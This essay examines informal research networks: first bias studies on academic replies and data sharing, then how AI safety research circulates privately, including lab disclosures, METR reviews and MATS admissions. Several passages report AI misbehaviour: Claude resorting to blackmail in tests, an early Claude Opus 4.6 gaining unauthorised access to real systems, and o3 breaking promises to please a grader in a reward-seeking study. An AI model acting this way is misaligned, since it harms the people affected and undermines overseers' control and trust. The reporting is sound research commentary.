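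Two decades later, *Positive bias for European men in peer reviewed applications for faculty position* (Holst and Hägg, 2017) updated the study at the Karolinska Institutet, a Swedish medical university, and again found bias, this time in favour of European men.

Biotechnology companies appoint academics to scientific advisory boards, often through personal contacts. In *From Bench to Board*, Ding, Murray and Stuart (2010) studied about 6,000 life scientists whose careers spanned more than 20 years and found that women were much less likely than men to join a board. The Robert H. Smith School of Business' *Why Are Corporate Boardrooms Still Overwhelmingly Male* reports that in a later version of the study, men were almost twice as likely to be invited, even after the researchers accounted for university prestige and other differences.

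The 2010 version measured who joined a board, so women turning down invitations could explain some of the gap. Interviews at one university suggest that many were never invited. One woman, who had been on the faculty for 25 years and did work relevant to cancer drugs, said nobody had ever asked her to advise a company. Men said their invitations came through a wide circle of friends and acquaintances, while women's came mostly from close colleagues. A woman with few distant acquaintances could therefore miss most invitations even if nobody decided to exclude her.

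Ding and colleagues were surprised to find that the gender gap was largest at the most prestigious universities, so an employer's prestige evidently didn't make up for whatever else women lacked.

Researchers could use the acknowledgements in journal articles to study informal help in the same way. Danús and colleagues found that scholars outside this network of informal help had less impact. Anyone with their data could calculate Coleman's index for men and women from the names each author thanks.

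### Emails to 6,548 professors

The people compared in all of these statistics may differ in ways that nobody recorded. An experimenter can avoid this problem by sending the same message under different names.

For *What Happens Before?* (2015), Milkman, Akinola and Chugh emailed 6,548 professors at 259 American universities. Each email came from a fictional prospective doctoral student who asked for ten minutes to discuss the professor's work and how to get involved in it. Half of the students asked to meet that day and half the following Monday. The researchers used twenty names, two for each sex in five groups: white, Black, Hispanic, Indian and Chinese. They chose names that people in a pilot survey had reliably matched to the intended sex and race.

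About 67% of the emails got a reply. The table shows how much more often professors replied to white men than to everyone else when the student asked to meet the following week:

| Discipline | Professors | Gap (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 265 | 25.3 | 7.3 |
| Education | 441 | 19.2 | 2.8 |
| Human services | 188 | 17.3 | 5.3 |
| Engineering and computer science | 1,125 | 11.2 | 3.9 |
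| Health sciences | 343 | 10.6 | 19.4 |
| Life sciences | 1,051 | 10.5 | 4.1 |
| Natural sciences and mathematics | 850 | 7.9 | 2.1 |
| Social sciences | 1,379 | 7.9 | 3.4 |
| Humanities | 668 | 7.9 | 4.2 |
| Fine arts | 209 | −6.6 | 2.9 |

The average gap in reply rates, weighted by the number of professors, was about 10 points. For same-day requests, the gap was about 8 points smaller, so it nearly disappeared. Behavioral Scientist's *Informal Biases Impede Women and Minorities at “Pathways” Leading into Academia* reports that the raw reply rates in business were 87% for white men and 62% for everyone else.

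"Everyone else" combines nine groups that professors did not treat equally. Indian and Chinese students had especially large gaps. For white women, the weighted average gap was only about 5 points, and it was clearly more than chance only in natural sciences and mathematics. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence about race than about sex.

Because the emails were identical, differences in the students' ability or research interests can't explain the gap. Professors may still have guessed at ability from the names, and they may have taken some emails from Indian and Chinese students for mass mailings from abroad. That guess might be right on average and still harm a student who had sincerely written to one professor. The experiment used only two names for each combination of sex and race, so some of the differences could also come from other things a particular name suggests,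 such as social class.

The experiment also tested whether professors favoured students like themselves, and mostly they didn't. Female professors were about 2 percentage points more likely to reply to female students than the rest of the pattern would predict, which could easily be chance. Chinese professors were the only ones who clearly favoured their own group, by about 9 points. White men therefore seem to have benefited from a bias that most professors shared, which the term "homophily" describes poorly.

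A 10-point gap matters most when a student has few people to ask. Suppose professors reply to 70% of white men and 60% of other students. If only one professor works on the topic, the chance of getting no reply is 30% for a white man and 40% for another student. If three do, and they decide independently, the chances fall to about 3% and 6%. Invisible colleges tend to form in small specialties, which are closer to the first case.

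### Requests for papers and data

In *Sharing of science is most likely among male scientists*, Massen, Bauer and colleagues (2017) studied requests for papers and data, which are closer to what insiders exchange than a quick reply to a student. Four of the researchers, two men and two women, emailed 288 scientists in comparative psychology and social cognition to ask for a copy of a recent paper. They later asked 106 of those scientists whether they would share data. About 78% sent the paper and 58% were willing to share data. Men asked by another man were the most likely to agree, by about 15 points over every other gender combination, and the researchers suggested that an "old boy" network might explain this.

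Van de Velde and Heller reanalysed the results in *The data do not support the existence of an 'Old Boy network'* (2020). The original statistical model left out the simple effect of matching the sex of the two people but included a more complicated version of it. With the simple effect added, a pattern at least this strong would arise by chance about 6% of the time. Van de Velde and Heller also tried the original procedure on random data, and it produced a significant effect in nearly 30% of runs instead of the expected 5%. Massen, Bauer and colleagues stood by their conclusion in *Reply to* (2020).

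The critics are right about the statistics, but they go too far in calling the network a "mirage", because a result that just misses the usual threshold in a small sample is inconclusive. The design also has a weakness that better statistics wouldn't fix. Only two men and two women sent the requests, so an apparent difference between the sexes could come from other differences among those four people.

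In *Estimating social bias in data sharing behaviours*, Acciai, Schneider and Nielsen (2023) ran a larger experiment and registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to find a pattern by trying many analyses. They wrote to 1,634 authors who had stated in *PNAS* or a *Nature* journal that their data were available on request. The requests came from fictional students with Chinese or English names, at universities of higher or lower prestige in the United States and China.

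None of the registered hypotheses held up. Authors were about as willing to share with women as with men, and they didn't clearly favour students from the more prestigious universities. Among students at American universities, they were 5 points more willing to share with one at Baylor than with one at Carnegie Mellon, though this could be chance. The researchers suggest that authors may see someone at a stronger university as a more dangerous competitor. They cite an earlier experiment on 200 economists that also found a negligible difference between responses to requests from Columbia University and the University of Warsaw.

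These results are evidence against a large effect of prestige on requests of this kind. They can't rule out an effect of a few points, and the larger experiment left out universities in the top and bottom tenth of the rankings, where an effect would be easiest to see.

Among authors who opened the email, students with Chinese names were 7 percentage points less likely to get a reply. The gap was 10 points for men, with no clear gap for women. The researchers treat this difference between men and women as only suggestive because none of their registered hypotheses had been confirmed. There is further reason for caution because they hadn't registered replies as an outcome and used only one man's name and one woman's name for each group. But the lower reply rate for Chinese names agrees with Milkman and colleagues' finding for Chinese students.

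The failure rate is by far the largest number in the experiment. Only 54% of the authors replied, and only 14% shared any data or offered to. In the survey of geneticists around 2000, respondents said that about 10% of their requests for data and materials had failed. The two groups worked in different fields about twenty years apart, and the geneticists may have forgotten some refusals. But the geneticists presumably wrote mostly to people who had heard of them, while the fictional students were strangers with Gmail addresses. Being unknown may therefore hurt a newcomer's chances much more than having the wrong name or university.

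None of these experiments can confirm this, because every sender was a stranger or close to one. Someone could test it by randomly assigning real newcomers to send the same request with or without an introduction from a mutual colleague. For invisible colleges, the effect of an introduction matters more than that of sex or prestige alone, because access to introductions is what separates insiders from outsiders.

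### Attempts to reduce the bias

When Wennerås and Wold studied the Swedish research council, it already tried to prevent favouritism by barring committee members from scoring applicants they had links to. The remaining members still gave those applicants higher scores. The rule didn't remove the advantage, and we can't tell whether it reduced it. Committee members know who their colleagues' protégés are, and they will be judging other applications with those same colleagues.

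Wennerås and Wold wanted the scores to be public. Reviewers did not resign in large numbers after the court opened the files, so the usual fear that publicity would drive them away seems exaggerated. Publicity lets outsiders detect bias, but the later findings at the Karolinska Institutet suggest that publicity alone doesn't end bias.

Hiding names addresses the problem more directly. Wennerås and Wold cite several experiments in which both men and women rated the same work higher when they thought a man had done it, and the difference disappeared when they didn't know the person's sex. A grant committee or conference can hide names on written proposals, though in a small specialty the reviewers may recognise the author from the topic. This doesn't work for personal requests, because nobody can ask to join a conversation anonymously.

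Another common proposal is to put more women and minorities in charge. Milkman and colleagues found no correlation between the share of women and minorities in a discipline or university and how much bias students met there. That fits their finding that most professors shared the bias. But women gave a larger share of the invited talks at the Gordon virology conferences that women chaired. Both results are only correlations, but they could both hold. A professor who gets an email from a stranger can judge the sender only by name, while a chair picks speakers she has heard of, so a chair with different contacts will think of different people.

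Open calls are meant to replace those contacts. Suppose male insiders in the field where 88% of men's ties are to men fill a 20-place workshop by nominating people they know. They would invite two or three women on average, compared with four if they drew names at random from the whole field. An open call can close that gap only if it reaches people outside the insiders' circle. If news of it spreads by word of mouth, the applicants may be as unrepresentative as the nominees. The organisers still have to choose among the applicants, and the email experiment suggests they should do so without seeing names.

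Formal support may also replace missing contacts. Ding and colleagues found that the gap in advisory board membership depended partly on how much support for commercial work a university offered. In the interviews, some women said that a university office that helped researchers patent and license discoveries had made up for their lack of business contacts. Men mostly found the office useless because they already knew whom to call. Mentoring schemes rest on the same idea, but comparing their members with other researchers would exaggerate the benefit, since ambitious people are more likely to sign up. A scheme with more applicants than mentors could assign places by lottery and follow both the applicants who got a place and those who didn't.

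The timing of requests may matter too. Professors showed little bias when a student asked to meet the same day. Perhaps a same-day request makes them think about whether they are free, while a request for next week gives them time to consider whether the student is worth meeting. If so, a group might treat newcomers more fairly by answering each request to join as it arrives, under a fixed rule. This would be easy to try, but one experiment about meetings is only weak evidence that it would help.

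The simplest remedy for data is to make requests unnecessary. Acciai and colleagues recommend that journals and funders require authors to release their data wherever possible, as the Human Genome Project's funders did for DNA sequences. A stranger in Chongqing can download a public file as easily as a friend down the hall. Some data are too large or too private to post, and authors often write "available on request" to get round a journal's rules. Most journals allow this. A review of 318 biomedical journals, cited by Acciai and colleagues, found that only 12% explicitly made sharing data a condition of publication.

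## Private circulation of AI safety research

Evidence on how AI safety research circulates privately is patchy. Most of it comes from participants' remarks and from disclosures by frontier labs and their reviewers.

### Shared documents and group chats

People working on AI risk have long circulated ideas in Google Docs shared by invitation. One researcher read a small sample of these documents, on how governments and companies might manage the risk. The writers all seemed to assume that a reasonable investment in technical work could make advanced AI both safe and competitive. Many technical researchers doubted that any feasible investment would be enough, but some of them had said so only in private. The two groups were therefore planning for different problems, and each had information the other needed, much like Crick and the biochemists at Harvard.

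Some of the secrecy was official policy. In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California and one of the first organisations to work on AI risk, began keeping its results private by default. MIRI worried that its work might help others build more powerful AI before anyone knew how to make it safe. Its director, Nate Soares, also wrote that "researchers shouldn't have walls inside their minds", meaning that people think more freely if they don't have to ask whether each idea is safe to publish. The policy was still in force more than four years later. Outsiders knew that MIRI was withholding results, whereas Flerov had to infer the secrecy about fission research from a gap in the journals.

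In *Private alignment research sharing and coordination* (September 2022), a newcomer to AI safety research writing as porby imagined an independent researcher who discovers a training trick that makes models both safer and much more capable. Publishing it could speed up dangerous AI, and so could asking about it on a public forum. The researcher could ask a trusted insider privately, but doesn't know any.

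porby proposed a central hub where anyone could submit work but only approved people could read it, and asked about a dozen people in the field what they thought. Most said it might be useful, but there were "zero enthusiastic takers" for the job of connecting people who couldn't see each other's work. porby also came to expect that large organisations would submit nothing they wouldn't publish openly. In biology and physics, NIH staff and librarians had done this sort of work as part of their paid jobs.

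porby's researcher is hypothetical, and a dozen people is a small sample. But porby was reporting the failure of a cherished idea, so there is little reason to doubt the account. One commenter, a few days into this kind of research, already had the problem. The commenter was recording ideas in a Slack channel, a kind of group chat, for a mentor to look at, but didn't know whom to invite. Group chats have otherwise left little public record, so it's hard to say how much news travels through them.

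### Offices, meetings and drafts

METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests AI models and investigates their risks, has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works out of Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some lab staff. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes this disclosure to argue that METR isn't independent enough to check on a lab. The disclosure is credible because it counts against METR. It shows that lab staff and outside researchers work in the same building, but not what they tell each other.

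Researchers at competing AI labs probably share general ideas privately more often than details. A former OpenAI researcher has said that breakthroughs tend to spread informally. But Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is "very tough socially and legally" for labs to share detailed information privately with competitors. Cotra works at METR and often talks to lab researchers, who follow other labs' work mainly through public papers and reports, which rarely give enough detail to be as helpful as they could be. Cotra was arguing for more publication and so had a reason to stress this, but the account fits Collins's finding that laser builders could hear that a method worked long before they could make it work themselves.

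Off-the-record meetings are harder to study because their rules discourage participants from describing them. The Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, held an early one in Puerto Rico in January 2015, without journalists. Many participants then signed a public letter on research priorities, so at least some of the conclusions became public quickly.

The best-documented channel is the draft that a lab sends to a chosen reviewer. In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work. According to METR, Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts with it and supplied further non-public evidence, some of it verbally. Both the report and METR's review went through several revisions as a result. For a later report, on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received a revised version on 3 March that Anthropic still hadn't made public on 12 March. These accounts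 are more reliable than recollections of office conversations, because METR published them soon afterwards and Anthropic could have corrected any mistakes.

### Why safety work stays unpublished

Some safety research goes unpublished simply because writing a paper takes time. A safety team that has learned what it needed to know may prefer to start the next experiment. This probably explains much of the unpublished work, and the effort involved was also the most common reason geneticists gave for withholding data.

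Some safety work is also commercially valuable. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It began as a safety technique, but it also makes models more helpful to customers. If labs behave like von Hippel's steel firms, they will publish least about the safety methods that most help sell products.

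The published record doesn't fit very well with the idea that labs withhold commercially valuable safety research. Delaney and colleagues found 80 relevant papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024, and 39% of them were about improving human feedback. Perhaps labs do so much of this research because of its commercial value that they publish a lot of it even if they hold back most. Counting papers can't settle this, since it leaves out everything unpublished.

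Concern for reputation can also discourage labs from publishing safety research. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude had resorted to blackmail in some of its tests, and many news articles treated this as a scandal about Claude. A lab that ran the same tests but did not publish the results would have avoided the bad press. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had placed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become especially cautious about papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than rivals.

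Finally, some findings are kept private because publishing them could be dangerous. A paper on how to get past a model's safeguards can help people misuse the model. Anthropic and OpenAI gave no details of the weaknesses they found in widely used cryptography. Delaney and colleagues point out that this reason applies to some topics much more than others. Research on interpretability, or what happens inside a model, is relatively safe to publish, but some research on resisting attacks isn't.

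Outsiders often can't tell a company's real reason for withholding information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that its redactions removed information that "could accelerate other AI developers". A company might remove such information to protect its lead over competitors or because it fears a race to build dangerous AI.

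### Are labs hoarding safety research?

In 2025 some people in the field began to argue that labs might be hoarding safety research by withholding important findings for commercial gain. A lab that alone knows how to keep its AI agents under control can advertise its models as the safest, but it loses that advantage if it publishes the method. If it publishes a problem without a solution, it may attract regulation. Hoarding would lead researchers elsewhere to duplicate the work, and other labs might build powerful models without the best safety methods.

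The evidence comes largely from current and former staff. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that much of the company's safety work was unpublished. A former OpenAI policy researcher described facing more and more obstacles to publishing. Two Anthropic researchers said that their company was mostly willing to publish, though it didn't publish everything. All of these people were in a position to know, but they were few and mostly anonymous, and the former staff may be out of date or have a grudge. Together, the accounts are good evidence that labs leave safety work unpublished, but much weaker evidence of why.

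Labs may have a commercial reason to keep some safety research private, because customers pay for reliability and the same research often improves reliability while lowering the risk of catastrophe. For example, an agent that secretly uses computing power for its own ends costs the customer money, and it may also be an early sign of something much worse. A lab gains little by keeping research private if it only lowers the risk of catastrophe. Customers have little reason to pay for that, since a catastrophe would harm everyone, whichever company's model they had chosen.

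The claim of hoarding is therefore plausible but unproven. A confidential survey of lab researchers, like Campbell and colleagues' survey of geneticists, would help test it. Respondents could list the safety projects they finished in a given year and, for each one left unpublished, explain why.

### What labs do publish

Labs also publish a lot, including things that make them look bad. They release system cards, long documents describing how they tested a new model, and they write papers with outside groups and sometimes with each other. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) came out in October 2025 together with two reviews, one internal and one by METR.

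Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has sections on what the company redacted and on the limitations of its argument. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary, the report runs to 186 pages and discloses a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a filter. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by Zvi Mowshowitz, discusses two more embarrassing disclosures. Anthropic had let agents with access to sensitive resources run unmonitored, and it had directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour during a production run. Mowshowitz gave the company credit for disclosing much that it didn't have to, provided it hadn't left out the worst.

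OpenAI disclosed nine incidents of misaligned behaviour in September 2026 (Last Week in AI, 2026). A lab that cared only about its image would probably not have published any of them. But we don't know how many incidents there were in total, so we can't tell whether these were most of them or a small selection.

### What reviewers saw that the public didn't

Reviewers who have read both the internal and public versions of a lab's report can say whether the public one misleads. In its August report, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that conclusion for METR, using the internal version, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models weren't capable enough to do such harm. They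 called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples in the internal version that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think that its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This is good evidence that outsiders were missing something important. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but Jurkovic and colleagues report that it redacted nothing and that their conclusions didn't change. They published criticism of the company, which suggests that the veto didn't make them soften it. However, the review was fairly brief and relied on a single document that Anthropic had written, so METR could have missed further problems.

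METR had much more access for its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated that the capabilities of Anthropic's models were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at released models could have argued that the pace hadn't changed apart from one jump. The acceleration became clear only when the unreleased models were included.

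Anthropic's public account of how much AI was speeding up research had also been less worrying than the one in its private report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's summary, compares the two. Anthropic said publicly that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private report, its central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that it was "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public statement was consistent with the central estimate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3. This mattered because, according to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning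 threshold.

The gap isn't always so large. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR stated that, apart from redactions noted in the report, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Mowshowitz also observes that lab insiders had been saying loudly for some time that progress was speeding up. Outsiders had heard the conclusion but couldn't check the evidence.

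Insiders can miss things too, and an outside review helped Anthropic learn about its own model. In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to another organisation's real systems during a security test. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic's search of about 141,000 transcripts found three similar incidents but missed some of the relevant transcripts. The company found the rest in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious.

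### How long outsiders wait

In a few cases we know roughly when insiders had a finding and when the public got it:

| Finding | Insiders had it | Public got it | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 March 2026 | After 12 March 2026 | More than 9 days |
| Evidence in METR's report on four companies | 16 March 2026 | 19 May 2026 | 64 days |
| Risks described in Anthropic's August report | 15 July 2026 | 14 August 2026 | 30 days |
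| Fourth break-in by Claude | August 2026 | 9 September 2026 | 9 to 39 days |
| Anthropic's private estimate of its speed-up | 14 August 2026 | 5 November 2026 | 83 days |

For the two risk reports, the first date is the last day of the period they cover, so insiders had known some of the facts for longer. The last row assumes that Anthropic finished the private version by the time it published the public one.

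These leads are shorter than the roughly five months that members of the NIH groups typically reported, but AI research moves faster. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol on 22 September 2026 and GPT-6.1 Sol a week later. If a follow-up experiment takes a month, someone with an 83-day lead can finish two and most of a third before an outsider hears of the original result.

The sample is too small and biased to give a typical lead. Every row involves Anthropic, and four of the five depend partly on METR, which publishes unusually precise dates. A paper held for the full six months under Google DeepMind's embargo would have a longer lead than any in the table. As in cryptography, findings that nobody releases can't appear.

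Other factors bias the evidence toward longer leads. When a researcher posts a result within days of getting it, usually nobody records the date of the finding, so the fastest cases are missing too. Formal risk reports also go through reviews and redactions that an ordinary paper may not need. The missing slow cases probably matter more, because the lead can't be shorter than zero, but a secret can last for years.

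### News without the model

In most of the earlier sciences, outsiders who learned of new results could use them in their own work. A TEA laser was cheap to build, and a theoretical physicist with a preprint needed little more than paper. Experimental particle physicists, however, depended on a few very expensive accelerators. AI safety researchers outside the labs are often similarly dependent on them, because the labs hold the models these researchers most need to study.

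A study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, is a good example. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, wanted to know whether a model learns to please the grader instead of doing what its developers want. This is hard to see from the model's behaviour when both want the same thing, so they made the model believe that they wanted different things:

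1. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and company leaders who prefer honesty.
2. They trained a second copy on documents that swapped these preferences.
3. They gave both copies a task in which the model had to choose between finishing the work and keeping a promise to a supervisor.
4. They measured how much more often the first copy broke the promise.

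They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. With an early version, the first copy broke its promise 40% of the time and the second 24%, a gap of 16 percentage points. With a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, a gap of 78 points. Each figure comes from about 300 attempts, so chance can't explain the wider gap. But they studied only one training run, and the trend appeared on only some of the tasks.

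Apollo's researchers could study these versions of o3 only because they were working with OpenAI. Someone with access only to the finished model could not have seen how its behaviour changed during training, even if they had thought of the method first.

Højmark and colleagues also tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download. After training that taught it to cheat on tests, its behaviour shifted towards what the grader wanted by an average of 86 points, up from 33 before the training. An outsider with enough hardware could therefore check that the method works, but could not check the main finding about o3.

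Early access to a draft is also of little use to someone who lacks the computing power to run the next experiment. Peter Wildeford, in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, wrote that AI companies use their models with "like 10,000x more compute" than the public has. This was a rough remark, not a measurement, but if it is right and computing power is the only limit, a job that takes a lab one hour would take an outsider almost 14 months.

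How much researchers need access to a lab depends on the topic. Delaney and colleagues note that researchers can improve interpretability methods without the largest models, so an academic with a downloaded model can still contribute to that work. Researchers who want to study how a frontier model changes during training need a lab to give them access.

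## Who belongs to AI safety networks and how access is being widened

Nobody keeps a membership list for AI safety's informal networks. The closest substitutes are records of who writes papers together, counts of where those papers come from, and data on who applies to join the field.

### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, compared AI safety researchers with AI ethics researchers, who mostly study present harms such as biased systems. They used keywords and then a language model to select 6,442 papers on either subject from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Their author network covers the 4,564 people who wrote at least two of the selected papers.

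Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of coauthor ties were between people in the same camp. If the camps are about equal in size, random mixing would give about 50%, so they are roughly two-thirds of the way from random mixing to complete separation. Chains of up to five coauthor ties linked 16.9% of pairs from different camps, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the camp labels at random.

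The division is probably real, but smaller than it looks, because some of the 83.1% comes from the method. Roytburg and Miller assigned authors to camps according to their papers, so sharing a paper makes coauthors more likely to be put in the same camp. Suppose that everyone writes two papers with different coauthors, and that a coin toss decides whether each paper is about safety or ethics. If another toss settles the camp of anyone with one of each, coauthors will be in the same camp 62.5% of the time, even though nobody prefers either subject. Shuffling the labels doesn't detect this effect, because it breaks the link between authors and their papers.

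Roytburg and Miller also call the connection between the camps fragile, because the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between them. The figure was still 52.9% when the camp labels were shuffled among the authors, so almost any two groups of these authors would depend on the same few people.

The study provides little evidence about informal ties. It leaves out preprints, journals and company reports, which include much of what AI safety researchers read. Coauthors surely exchange results early, but people who never write a paper together may still read each other's drafts. AI safety researchers often thank the people who commented on a draft, so someone could use these acknowledgements to map informal ties, as Danús and colleagues did in political science.

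Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, counted 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from January 2020 to March 2025. Six American universities produced 795 of them and five companies produced 383. But Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each received far more citations for this work than any of the universities did. Citations show whose published research people use, but not who hears about it first. The count also reveals little about outsiders, because Strauss and colleagues chose the eleven institutions in advance. A paper by an independent researcher appears only if a coauthor works at one of them.

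### Who applies

In computer science as a whole, *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* (2025) found that white, East Asian and Indian researchers co-authored papers with members of their own group more often than chance would predict, but found no such tendency by gender.

Some of the most detailed figures for AI safety come from MATS, a fellowship that places about 120 people with about 100 mentors in each cohort. According to MATS's *C6 — Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?*, women's share of the applicants who gave their gender rose from 24% to 31% over four cohorts, the last in summer 2026. Across those cohorts, 8.2% of the men and 7.8% of the women met the mentors' standard. This is some evidence against a large bias in selection, though similar rates could hide a bias if the women who applied were stronger on average.

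Applicants are also fairly highly educated. MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports that 20% of applicants were at doctoral level in the sixth cohort and 28% in the ninth.

The applicants are trying to enter the field, and most of them fail. Women could be 31% of applicants and still be a much smaller share of the researchers who receive unpublished drafts. The figures don't cover country either. A survey of the whole field could ask about gender, country and background, and whose drafts people had read in the past month.

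### The charge of insularity

Critics say that AI safety researchers talk mostly to each other. *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, describes funders and researchers who live and work in a few buildings in a few cities, mainly in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. It argues that this creates "an intellectual bubble where groupthink may be mistaken for truth". The article is more credible because it also criticizes Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, which is one of the field's largest donors.

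Several researchers make more specific complaints in the article. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in one kind of interpretability "misguided" and blamed it on the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Language-processing researchers said newcomers to interpretability ignore mainstream academic venues and so "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods. Another group examined claims that AI systems scheme against their developers. They noted that most of the papers came from "a small set of overlapping authors" who already expected very powerful AI soon, and compared these authors to the researchers who over-interpreted apes' sign language fifty years ago.

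In Crane's terms, these critics are describing a school, which shuts out criticism, rather than an invisible college.

The main defense of this tight network is that the field is young and, because most academics dismissed it as fringe until recently, its members had few other people to talk to. A tight network also spreads work quickly. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a very long time in AI. Much of the field's work is free to read online, and people discuss it in detail within days. The field also trains newcomers through programs such as MATS, where applications rose from 1,184 for the sixth cohort to 2,210 for the tenth.

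I think this reply explains the insularity better than it refutes it.

Outsiders can read the papers that safety researchers post online, but critics complain that these researchers don't read outsiders' work or submit their own to outsiders' criticism. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, wrote in 2023 that when he asked safety researchers why they didn't publish in academic venues, one common answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

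There is still little evidence of harm. Reinventing a known method wastes time, but nobody in the article counts how often it happens. Roytburg and Miller's figures also suggest that ethics researchers keep to themselves nearly as much as safety researchers do, so some of this separation may be normal for academic specialties.

### More people or more publication

People in the field have tried several ways of widening access. Some admit more people to the circle, and others make what the circle knows public:

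| Measure | Who gets in | What becomes public | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | About 120 fellows per cohort | Whatever fellows publish | Postdocs learning Feynman diagrams at Princeton |
| LessWrong | Anyone can read and newcomers can post | Every post | CERN's public list of preprints |
| Alignment Forum | Authors whom existing members trust | Every post | Endorsement on arXiv |
| Access to a lab's models | Researchers the lab selects | Often only what the lab approves | Visits to laboratories with a working laser |
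| Frontier Model Forum | Six companies | Very little | Chemical companies sharing news of dioxin's dangers |
| Outside evaluators | A few reviewers | Their conclusions, with some redactions | Reporters at Asilomar |
| Auditors under the 2026 accord | Auditors the companies hire | Nothing that the accord is known to require | Reviewers with clearance in weapons laboratories |

People can learn tacit knowledge in a fellowship that they mostly can't get from a public post, but a post can reach thousands of people who will never get a fellowship.

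### MATS

MATS received 2,203 applications for its summer 2026 cohort and made 126 offers (5.7%), according to its *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*. A language model first removed the clearly unsuitable applicants. Language models then scored the remaining 1,991 against set criteria, and 804 went on to apply to particular mentors. The mentors ranked 189 of them, and the 63 who were ranked but got no offer went on a waiting list.

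Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, earlier put its acceptance rate at about 15%. At that rate, about 330 of the summer 2026 applicants would have received offers. Once admitted, fellows have a much better chance of staying. MATS reports that in recent cohorts about 80% of the fellows who applied for a funded extension of six to twelve months got one.

MATS pays fellows a stipend and covers their housing and travel, so money should be less of a barrier than at a Gordon conference. Contacts still seem to help applicants. MATS's *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* reports that mentors ranked 19.6% of applicants who had a referee at an AI safety organisation and 7.2% of other applicants. Much of this gap could reflect experience, since people usually get such a referee by working in the field. Of the 189 ranked applicants, 140 had no such referee, so the programme admits people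 from outside the network.

The scoring also favours people who are already close to the field. For applicants to the empirical track, research skills make up half of the score, and MATS multiplies that part by 0.6 if an applicant's experience is in a distant area. An applicant from a distant area who earned full marks before this adjustment would therefore score 80 instead of 100. This is a reasonable way to find people who can start quickly, but it works against bringing in ideas from other fields.

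MATS also tests what applicants believe. According to its *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, MATS had applicants rank various AI risks and scored how well their order matched a reference order, aiming to find people working on safety "for the right reasons". If critics worry that everyone in a field thinks alike, choosing newcomers partly by whether they agree will make the problem worse, though a fellowship can fairly prefer applicants who care about its mission.

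The mentors are insiders too. *MATS mentor selection* says that the programme chooses them partly by asking experts in the field which research directions are good. It reports that for winter 2024–25, 87 prospective mentors asked for 223 fellows in total, and MATS expected to accept only 80. Established researchers therefore influence who the mentors are, and the mentors choose the fellows, much as participants at a Gordon conference elect the chair who decides on later admissions.

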